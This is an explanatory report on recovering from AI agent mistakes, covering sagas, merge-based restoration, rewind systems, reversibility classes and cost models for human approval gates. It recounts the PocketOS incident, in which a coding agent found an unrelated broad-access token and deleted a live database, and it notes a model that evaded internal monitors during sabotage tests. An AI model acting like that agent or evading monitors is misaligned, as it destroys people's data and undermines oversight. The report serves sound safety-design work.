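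A saga splits the long task into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that each take effect immediately. Each one has a compensating transaction, C. The software guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If any step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The table shows an invented saga in which the broker's agent moves a customer's insurance to a new car.

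| Step | What the agent does | Compensating step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates a policy for the new car | Cancel the new policy |
| 2 | Cancels the policy for the old car | Reinstate the old policy |
| 3 | Charges the customer £85 | Refund £85 |
| 4 | Sends the documents | Send a letter withdrawing them |

If the payment in step 3 fails, the software reinstates the old policy before cancelling the new one, because the opposite order would briefly leave the customer without insurance.

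A compensating step often can't just write the old value back. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a transaction reserves a seat on a flight and later has to cancel it. To use invented numbers, suppose there were 50 reservations before the transaction and there are 54 now, because three other people have booked since. The compensating step should subtract one, giving 53, because writing back 50 would drop the other three bookings from the count.

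Compensation can also fail. If the compensating code has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can't finish or be reversed. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest trying an alternative version of the step or having a programmer repair it. The saga holds no locks meanwhile, so other people can keep working. At the broker, a failed compensation should appear in the clerk's inbox, because the customer may have two policies until someone resolves the failure.

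Sometimes finishing an interrupted task is better than reversing it. If an agent crashes after correctly reformatting 2,000 addresses, undoing those changes would waste good work. The software can save its position at intervals and resume from the last saved point. This suits steps that will eventually succeed if retried.

In the original method, a programmer wrote the steps and their compensations in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. The developer therefore has to attach a compensating operation to each tool, and the harness has to save that operation's arguments when the step finishes. Some tools won't have a good compensating operation. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a fired missile can't be recalled, and that a sent letter can only be corrected by sending another. An agent should leave such steps until last, so that a later failure is less likely to require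 undoing them.

### When the clerk has edited the same records

Suppose the agent that misreads the postcode format has changed 1,200 records, and the clerk has since corrected 40 of them by hand, fixing wrong phone numbers in 28 and the agent's wrong postcodes in 12. The application has saved each record as it was before the agent's change.

| Method | Agent's changes reversed | Clerk's corrections | Left for the clerk to check |
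|---|---|---|---|
| Full restoration | 1,200 | All 40 lost | Nothing, but the clerk has to notice the loss and redo the work |
| Restoration only where nothing has changed since | 1,160 | All 40 kept | 40 records, about 22 minutes |
| Three-way merging | 1,188 | All 40 kept | 12 records, about 7 minutes |

The times assume 33.2 seconds per decision, as in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues.

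Three-way merging does best because it works on single fields. A program compares the value before the agent's change, the value the agent wrote and the value now:

1. If the agent didn't change the field, the program keeps the current value.
2. If the agent changed it and its value is still there, the program puts the old value back.
3. If somebody has changed the field since, the program keeps the current value and lists the record for a person.

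For the 28 records with new phone numbers, the program undoes the postcode change and keeps the new phone number. It leaves the other 12 alone, which is probably right, since the clerk has already corrected those postcodes.

The method can wrongly reverse a value that a person relied on but didn't change. If the clerk phoned a customer and confirmed that the new postcode was correct, the program would still reverse it because the clerk didn't edit the field. An application could avoid this by letting the clerk mark a value as confirmed.

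Merged customers are harder to separate. The audit log has full copies of both R. Patels' records from August, so a program can recreate customer 4771 and give each man his policies back. But suppose colleagues have added nine notes (an invented number) to the merged record in the seven months since. Comparing the old and new data won't show which R. Patel reported a scratched door. The clerk has to read each note and may have to ring both men.

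All of these methods except full restoration also need a log that separates the agent's changes from the clerk's, which a shared login doesn't provide.

### Recovery tests on files, Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi tested the same three methods on text files in November 2026. They put four small files, which differed in their characters and line endings, through four situations with each method, for a total of 48 observations. All four files gave the same result every time.

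| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file after the agent | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited a different paragraph | Later work erased | Nothing reversed, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased | Nothing reversed, later work kept | Nothing reversed, later work kept |
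| The software couldn't save a copy first | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases that included it. The two cautious methods never erased later work, but they sometimes left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. Because the researchers chose the situations, these results show how the methods behave but can't be used to estimate how often recovery succeeds.

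They also ran 32 tests with Git, which stores the versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database. In one Git test, the agent saved a version and a colleague then saved another. The undo procedure moved the project back by one version. That removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's mistake there, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A button labelled "undo last change" could remove the work of the broker's clerk in the same way. In another test, the agent completed a merge of two lines of work. Undoing the merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been under way.

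The SQLite tests show that comparing the result with the starting state isn't enough to verify an undo. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check for a match would have passed even though the colleague's row was gone.

Another SQLite test involved a changed value. The database had already made the change permanent by the time the tool returned, so its built-in `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to cancel. What worked was to save the old value first and later write it back on one condition, that the field still held the agent's value. For the broker, such an instruction might look like this (invented values):

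`UPDATE customers SET postcode = 'LS6 2AB' WHERE id = 2206 AND postcode = 'LS62 AB'`

If the clerk has corrected the postcode in the meantime, the condition matches no rows and the correction stays in place. Waghmare and Sufi always finished the later edit before they started the reversal, so they didn't test what happens when somebody saves a change while a reversal is running.

An agent that shares the clerk's browser might close a tab containing a half-written note, and the application can't restore text it never stored. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost text in a rich-text editor. A page that saved the text in the browser after every keystroke recovered it each time, so saving drafts automatically is worth the small effort.

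### Repairing the past and replaying later work

An older approach keeps later work by doing it again. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an e-mail system whose administrators could go back in time, fix a mistake and return to the present. A slide from the same project, *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, names the three stages:

1. Rewind: the software returns the system's stored data to an earlier time.
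2. Repair: a person or program fixes the fault.
3. Redo: the software replays what users did after that time.

The replay is possible because the software logs users' requests before they enter the system, so it records what people were trying to do as well as the resulting data. The broker could rewind to 10:00, leave out the agent's faulty changes, and replay the clerk's 40 corrections along with everyone else's work.

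Replaying can produce different results from those people have already seen. Suppose a colleague quoted a customer £412 using one of the wrong postcodes, and the replay gives £388 (invented figures). The database is now correct, but the customer has a letter with the old price. Brown and Patterson's software tracks such visible inconsistencies and compensates for them, which at the broker would mean sending a second letter.

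The prototype slowed the e-mail system only slightly and could store days or weeks of logs on a single disk. But an e-mail system handles only a few standard kinds of request. A customer database with hundreds of operations would need a replay rule for each one, and would have to avoid sending real letters or payments again. Replay wouldn't resolve the Patels' nine notes either, because colleagues addressed them to the merged customer.

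Software can also rerun only the work that the mistake affected. For example, if colleagues prepared 15 quotes that morning and three used a wrong postcode, the software needs to recalculate only those three. To find them, it needs a log of which records each calculation read, not only which records changed. The three customers have still seen the old prices, so someone has to contact them.

Whichever method the broker uses, it shouldn't simply restart the agent afterwards. The University of Washington lecture notes *undo & selective replay* distinguish passing faults, such as a hardware glitch, from faults that recur under the same conditions. Restoring and replaying works for a passing fault, but a recurring one comes back unless somebody changes the input, the code or the environment. An agent given the same instruction and data may well misread the postcodes again.

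### Agents that rewind their own work

Some systems let the agent decide when to return to an earlier point in its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's conversation and the files in its work folder each time the model makes a decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The software restores both the conversation and the files to that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

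The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks with several requirements each. After each attempt, the test program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from its current state, and 87.8% when it could rewind. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

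In one task, AgentRewind helped by letting the agent undo a mistake without losing earlier work. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. A wrong setting overwrote those six. An agent that continued without rolling back tried to recreate them, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs, and met all ten requirements.

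Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring none of it. The table shows the results when the researchers removed one part of the system.

| What the software restores or keeps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Conversation, files and the agent's note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation and note, but not the files | 43.9% |
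| Nothing (the agent carries on) | 62.2% |

Agents scored lowest when their conversation was rolled back but the files were not. The same mismatch can arise at the broker if someone rolls back the database while the agent is still running. The agent would keep working as it remembers changes that no longer exist, so the harness should stop it before the rollback and have it reread the records afterward.

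AgentRewind can't reverse anything outside the work folder, such as a network request. The researchers also rely on a test program to show that the agent has failed, and the broker has no such program for merges. Their results don't show how a rewind would affect other people's edits, because only the agent was using the files.

Rewinding can also lead an agent to repeat an action that has already taken effect. Suppose the agent sends a refund at step 8, gets stuck at step 12 and returns to step 5. Its conversation no longer includes the refund, so it may send another. AgentRewind doesn't repeat the steps before the restored point, because it reads their results from a log. But step 8 comes after that point, so the agent will have a record of the refund only if its note includes one.

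According to Waghmare and Sufi, a system called ACRFence addresses this problem by recording irreversible effects and using that record to restrict what an agent may retry after a restoration. The broker's harness could do the same by keeping its list of payments and letters outside the data it rewinds. Idempotency keys help only if they also survive the rewind, or if the harness derives each key from the payment's purpose, such as refunding a particular cancelled policy.

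Research on reversal is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct a stored fact and systems that compensate for a half-finished task. Reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, is even rarer. The survey covers research on agents' memory more than business software, so it doesn't show how many commercial applications have a working undo.

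### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. At first, the company thought its recent backups were gone too. Its founder, Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses. The agent then sent Railway a single request that deleted the volume, which held the live database. According to Crane, this took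 nine seconds.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main events. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours so users could cancel them, but those requested by programs took effect immediately. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

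The missing delay had already affected another customer. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The post doesn't mention an agent, so the fault was dangerous for people as well.

Crane said that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared. Abdelwahab said that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. By either account, PocketOS had no recent backup to restore. It went back to a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

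Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a post by Crane, dated 27 April, confirming the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's announcement to Sunday 26 April and reports that the restoration took 30 minutes, counted from when Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. The whole episode lasted well over a day, since Crane's first post already described more than 30 hours without an answer.

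Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and now delays the deletion of backups too. This would probably have saved PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes. It wouldn't help with a mistake like the Patels' merge, which went unnoticed for seven months.

### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

The PocketOS case supports the rule that an agent's credentials must not give it access to the backups. If one token can delete both the data and the backups, the backups protect against disk failure but not against deletion by the agent.

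The broker should keep the backup credentials off any machine or folder that the agent can access. Leaving them out of the agent's settings isn't enough. The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it, which was in a file it could read. The backup program should be able to add new copies but not change or delete old ones.

Storing the copies elsewhere doesn't guarantee this separation. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that only copies exported off-site survive the deletion of a volume or project. It suggests a nightly export to storage at Railway or another provider. If the broker chose Railway and used the same account, a token with access to the whole account could presumably delete the exports too, so a separate account with its own login is safer.

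How an application restores a backup also affects later work. One of Railway's methods rebuilds the database as it was at a chosen moment and places it next to the live one. The live database keeps running, and someone copies back only the rows they need. The broker could recover the old postcodes this way without touching the clerk's 40 corrections. The method reaches back about four weeks, but not to before the customer switched it on.

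Railway also recommends practising a restoration and recording how long it takes and how old the copy is. If the broker makes a copy at 03:00 each night and the agent deletes the database at 10:42, the copy will be missing nearly eight hours of everyone's work. Railway's guide says that restoring an older backup removes the newer ones, whereas Railway's *Backups* says that they remain on the previous volume. A rehearsal can also show which is true before a customer has to choose a backup in an emergency.

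## Which actions need approval and which can rely on reversal

With saved copies and separate backups, the broker can correct many mistakes afterwards, so the application doesn't need to ask the clerk to approve every action. Developers commonly let reversible actions run freely and require a person's approval for irreversible ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. Otherwise, it favors actions that people can undo, such as saving a draft or moving a file to the recycle bin. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the EU's oversight requirements similarly, as calling for confirmation before high-impact actions and an undo function where technically feasible.

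The rule depends on four assumptions: the application can identify in advance which actions it can reverse, somebody notices a mistake in time, reversal takes little effort, and harm doesn't build up before the mistake is reversed.

### Four cases that break the rule

All the figures in these cases are invented.

Sometimes nobody can know in advance whether an action is reversible. Suppose the agent posts a customer's medical history in a chat channel that the broker shares with an outside claims assessor. The developer listed posting as reversible because the channel has a delete button. But if the assessor reads the message before the clerk deletes it, the assessor still knows what it said. A cautious developer therefore has to treat every message to an outsider as irreversible, even though many could be deleted before anyone read them.

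A mistake can also go unnoticed until the application can no longer reverse it. For example, the agent might delete a customer's proof of past claims from an application that keeps deleted documents for 30 days. The broker may not look for the proof until the policy comes up for renewal 11 months later.

Reversing an action may cost more than the action did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a cancelled reservation, an issued refund or a non-refundable ticket may need compensation instead of rollback. For example, an agent that wrongly cancels a flight can book it again, but the new fare may be £120 higher. The paper therefore recommends checking before the purchase or cancellation. It also warns that a question such as "shall I proceed?" may give the user too little information.

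Small errors can add up. Suppose the agent misreads a renewal rule and gives 3,000 customers a discount that is £4 too large. One such error would be easy to correct, but together they lose the broker £12,000. Recovering that money would cost £18,000, at £6 per customer for a letter and phone call.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes instead of just reversible and irreversible. The table lists one tool from each class and a comparable action at the broker.

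| Class | What recovery takes | Example tool | At the broker | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | `git_diff_staged` shows changes waiting to be saved | Looking up a customer | Run |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | `git_commit` saves a version of a project | Changing a postcode after saving the old one | Run, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | Booking a surveyor who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget that a person approved earlier |
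| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `git_reset` clears the list of changes waiting to be saved | Changing a colleague's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset it | `write_query` can change any data in a database | Emailing a policy to a customer | Never run without a person's authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration, so a change that an outsider has already seen doesn't qualify. Creating a table doesn't qualify either, because deleting it can leave a small internal table behind.

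To be cautious, the scheme initially puts each tool in the class of its most serious effect and puts unknown tools in R4. `write_query` is in R4 because it accepts almost any instruction, even though many of its uses are harmless. A developer can lower an action to R1 if the software confirms before each call that it has saved the old data. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class. A developer can't lower the class of a disclosure this way.

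Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with 333 of them in R0. Of the other 203, only 31 are in R1 and 115 are in R4, so most tools outside R0 take actions that can't be reversed. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with help from AI.

MCP already lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or connected to outside systems. The researchers could translate these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results disagreed with the registry on 118. The developers' labels were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 had labels that amounted to R0, so an application that relied on those labels would have run them without asking for approval. Either source could be wrong about a given tool, but the MCP labels cannot express R2.

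The registry has had little independent checking. Sufi rated 148 of a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. They matched for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 and R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in R1, R2 and R3. Of the 31 tools in R1, the class that may change data without asking, Sufi put 30 in a higher class. The reasons included different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Turan's simulated reviewers disagreed in much the same way about which actions were risky.

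### Replaying recorded runs

A finer classification should reduce approval requests, because restorable changes no longer need approval. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs in which an agent did simulated office and customer service tasks. For each policy, they counted how often it would have required approval in the 1,209 ordinary runs, and how many of 29 actions linked to successful attacks it would have held for a person to approve.

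| Policy | Requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions held |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask by reversibility class, and track what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with a copy saved first where possible | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the classes led to exactly as many approval requests as asking about every change. The 11 extra attack actions don't show the value of reversibility either, because they all depend on a separate rule that treats a visit to a web page as a possible data leak once the agent has read something.

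The choice of tasks may explain the result. Refunds, bookings and orders involve outsiders, so few of those changes would qualify for R1. The classes could save the clerk more requests on the broker's address job, which is mostly edits to stored fields, but the researchers didn't test a job of that kind.

### Classifying by algebra and by the way back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by their mathematical effect. An action is reversible if a second action exactly cancels it:

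a⁻¹ ∘ a = no change

One scheme classifies actions by whether their effects can be undone. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when deleting a file undoes its creation. An idempotent action, as the scheme uses the term, leaves the outside world unchanged, like reading a file. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action, such as a settled payment, has no remedy at a reasonable cost.

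Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. The classifications differ because they serve different purposes. Zhai and colleagues want to know whether an agent can still finish a task after the user changes the instructions halfway through, and a correction may be enough for that. At the broker, whether a correction is enough would depend on the email. A correction can fix a wrong appointment time, but it can't undo sending a medical history to the wrong person.

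Zhai and colleagues also calculate what share of an agent's tools are idempotent or reversible, as a measure of how well a task can absorb changes. This share doesn't depend on how often the agent uses each tool, so an agent with three idempotent or reversible tools and one that sends email scores 75% whether it sends one email or 3,000.

*POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), goes further and blocks an action automatically if it can't find a good enough way back:

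1. A developer records by hand how to reverse each tool's effect, if that is possible.
2. Before a call runs, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, given the current data.
3. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation with some loss scores less, and an irreversible or outside effect scores 0.
4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step.
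5. If no complete sequence exists, or the score is below 0.80, the program blocks the call.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service, with 150 runs for each model in each of three industries. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. In the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The program had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, though customers often want a return.

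Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. The researchers also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it improved the score by 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080. A program that refused to change anything might have done as well. Stronger models tended to lose points with the method, so it would probably help current leading models even less.

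### A cost test for approval gates

The blocked returns show that reversibility can't decide the question alone. An action may be irreversible and still be right, so the application also needs to consider how likely it is to be wrong and whether a reviewer would notice. A short calculation combines these considerations. Let:

- p be the chance that the action is harmful
- d be the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action
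- c be the cost of one review
- H be the expected loss if a harmful action runs

Without a gate, the expected loss is p × H. With a gate, the broker pays for the review and still suffers the harm that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × H. The gate is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

p × d × H > c

Reversibility enters through H. If r is the chance that somebody reverses the action in time, R is the cost of doing so, and L is the loss if nobody does, then:

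H = r × R + (1 − r) × L

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for when to check the fields that software reads from financial documents. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) assumes a perfect reviewer, so d is 1 and an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below 1 − c ÷ H. If a mistake is ten times as bad as an extra review, the agent should ask whenever that chance is below 90%. The paper also proves that losses rise when the agent consistently overestimates or underestimates its accuracy. The harness should therefore estimate p from past errors rather than from the agent's stated confidence.

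The next table applies the test to two actions at the broker. A review takes 33.2 seconds, which costs about 18p at an invented wage of £20 an hour. The attentive reviewer catches 76% of harmful actions, as people did with the fullest screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The habituated reviewer catches 5%, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts. The other figures are invented. Each action has a 1% chance of being harmful. A wrong postcode costs 50p if somebody reverses it in time, which happens in 90% of cases, and £30 otherwise, so H is £3.45. An email that reveals a customer's details to the wrong person costs £200 and can't be reversed.

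| Action | Reviewer | Loss the gate prevents (p × d × H) | Cost of review | Worth a gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a postcode | Attentive | 2.6p | 18p | No |
| Change a postcode | Habituated | 0.2p | 18p | No |
| Email a customer's details | Attentive | £1.52 | 18p | Yes |
| Email a customer's details | Habituated | 10p | 18p | No |

With the attentive reviewer, a gate pays once the expected loss exceeds about £24. With the habituated one, it has to exceed £360.

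The postcode result depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If nobody ever noticed it, H would rise to £30, the gate would prevent 23p of loss, and an attentive review would be worth its cost. The ability to restore the old postcode would be worth nothing, because nobody would know to use it.

The last row doesn't justify letting the emails go out unchecked. A habituated clerk may also answer in three seconds, at a cost of under 2p, and the gate would then pass the test. But the average loss per email would fall only from £2 to £1.90. The broker would do better to restore the clerk's attention, have software compare the recipient with the customer's record, or stop the agent from sending such emails. Otherwise the gate may mainly shift the blame to the clerk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning from a legal analysis that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", responsible for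 failures they couldn't realistically prevent.

### Wrongful refusals and spent attention

The test assumes that reviewers never refuse a legitimate action. If f is the chance that they do, and B is the cost of each such refusal, the condition becomes:

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × B

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the fullest screen refused 14% of legitimate requests. If each refusal costs the broker £2 in delay and extra work (an invented figure), this adds 28p to the cost of checking an email. The gate still prevents £1.52 of loss, so it remains worthwhile unless a refusal costs more than about £10.

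Each prompt also uses attention that the reviewer may need for a later request. In Turan's formula, each review lowers a tiring clerk's reliability by two percentage points. With ten emails still to check, one unnecessary postcode prompt would raise the expected loss on each email by 4p, or 40p in total. The prompt would prevent 2.6p of loss but cost 58p, including the clerk's time.

Turan's own penalty table shows how much the choice of policy depends on these omissions. It assigns 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 50 for running one that the system should have blocked. With those penalties and no fatigue, asking about almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan notes that a ratio less extreme than 50 to 1 would change which policy is best.

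A program that picks out suspicious actions will also raise false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 needless reviews per million harmless actions. At that rate, the broker's agent, making 3,600 changes an hour, would trigger about 36 false alarms an hour, which the clerk would need 20 minutes to check.

### When one mistake leads to many

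The test gives the wrong result if an application runs it separately on actions that share a cause. Each wrong discount costs only £4, so with a 1% chance of error and an attentive reviewer, a gate on one discount would prevent 3p of expected loss and fail the test. But all 3,000 wrong discounts came from a single misreading. If the harness groups the calls and prompts the clerk once about the discount rule, H is £12,000 and the gate prevents £91 of expected loss at a cost of 18p.

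Errors can also spread when the agent builds on its own unchecked work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a harm per action that grows as people review less:

cost per action = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm of one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors feed into later actions. If β is zero, the best choice is to review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise. If β is above zero, reviewing some actions can be best even when h is below c. In the paper's example, where h is a third of c, people should review about a fifth of the actions. The model treats reviewers as perfect and all actions as alike, so the broker can't use it to choose which fifth to review.

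In a long task, where to check depends partly on the order of the steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 55% chance of completing 30 steps without an error. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that places checks by comparing the time a person needs to confirm the work so far with the expected time to find a mistake later, correct it and have the agent redo the steps that followed. In a test with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, the extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

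The study used a simulated agent with planted errors. Its method minimises the time a person spends, not harm, and assumes that the agent can redo any step. If step 20 sends a letter, the clerk should check the first 19 steps before the letter goes out, regardless of the time calculation.

### Tiered policies in use

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, had three levels of control. It asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to supervise it in a "watch mode". It refused some high-risk tasks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* also describes automatic monitoring for threats. Operator's successor kept these controls and added others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

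According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* documentation, Codex asks for permission before it uses each application on a person's computer, and the person can choose "Always allow" to give standing permission. Codex may still ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action. At the broker, standing permission would cover both a postcode change and a merge, unless Codex judged the merge sensitive enough to ask about.

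Developers who build their own agents have to set the approval levels themselves. OpenAI's guide recommends that the agent ask for approval before any change and check the saved result before reporting success. One sample program rechecks an approved click immediately before making it, because the page may have moved.

OpenAI also monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company found this model significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions, which weakens the case for requiring approval for minor actions. But the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, so monitoring can't fully replace approval where a mistake would be serious.

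In 2025, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offered two ways to check an agent's proposed call before it ran. With "user confirmation", a person accepted or rejected the call. With "return of control", the application took over the call, so a person could change its arguments or add information first. At the broker, confirmation would suit an email, because the clerk only has to check the recipient and the content. Return of control would suit a merge, because the clerk may need to choose between two phone numbers.

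Other proposals add a level between letting the agent act freely and asking for approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lets low-risk reads run with a log entry and has the server check medium-risk operations. It requires the owner's renewed approval for outside messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software releases. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) suggests notifying the person and allowing a short time to cancel. This works only if somebody reads the notice in time, so it would give the broker little protection while the clerk is on the phone.

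The broker could combine these ideas as follows:

| Agent's action | What the application does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer | Runs it and logs it | Nothing changes |
| Reformat an address | Saves the old value, runs it and includes it in the summary | Reversal is cheap, and a sample check can find common errors |
| Apply a new discount rule | Asks once, before the first customer | One error would affect thousands |
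| Merge two customers | Asks, with both records on screen | People notice late, and separating the records is slow |
| Email a customer's details | Compares the recipient with the record, then asks | Nobody can take it back |
| Export all customer records | Refuses | The loss could be very large, and the job doesn't need it |

These levels should change as the broker learns how often the agent is wrong. If a wrong merge costs £40 on average (an invented figure) and the clerk is attentive, the gate stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.6% of merges are wrong. To be 95% confident of that, the clerk would have to check about 500 randomly chosen merges without finding an error, and repeat the check whenever the agent's model changes.
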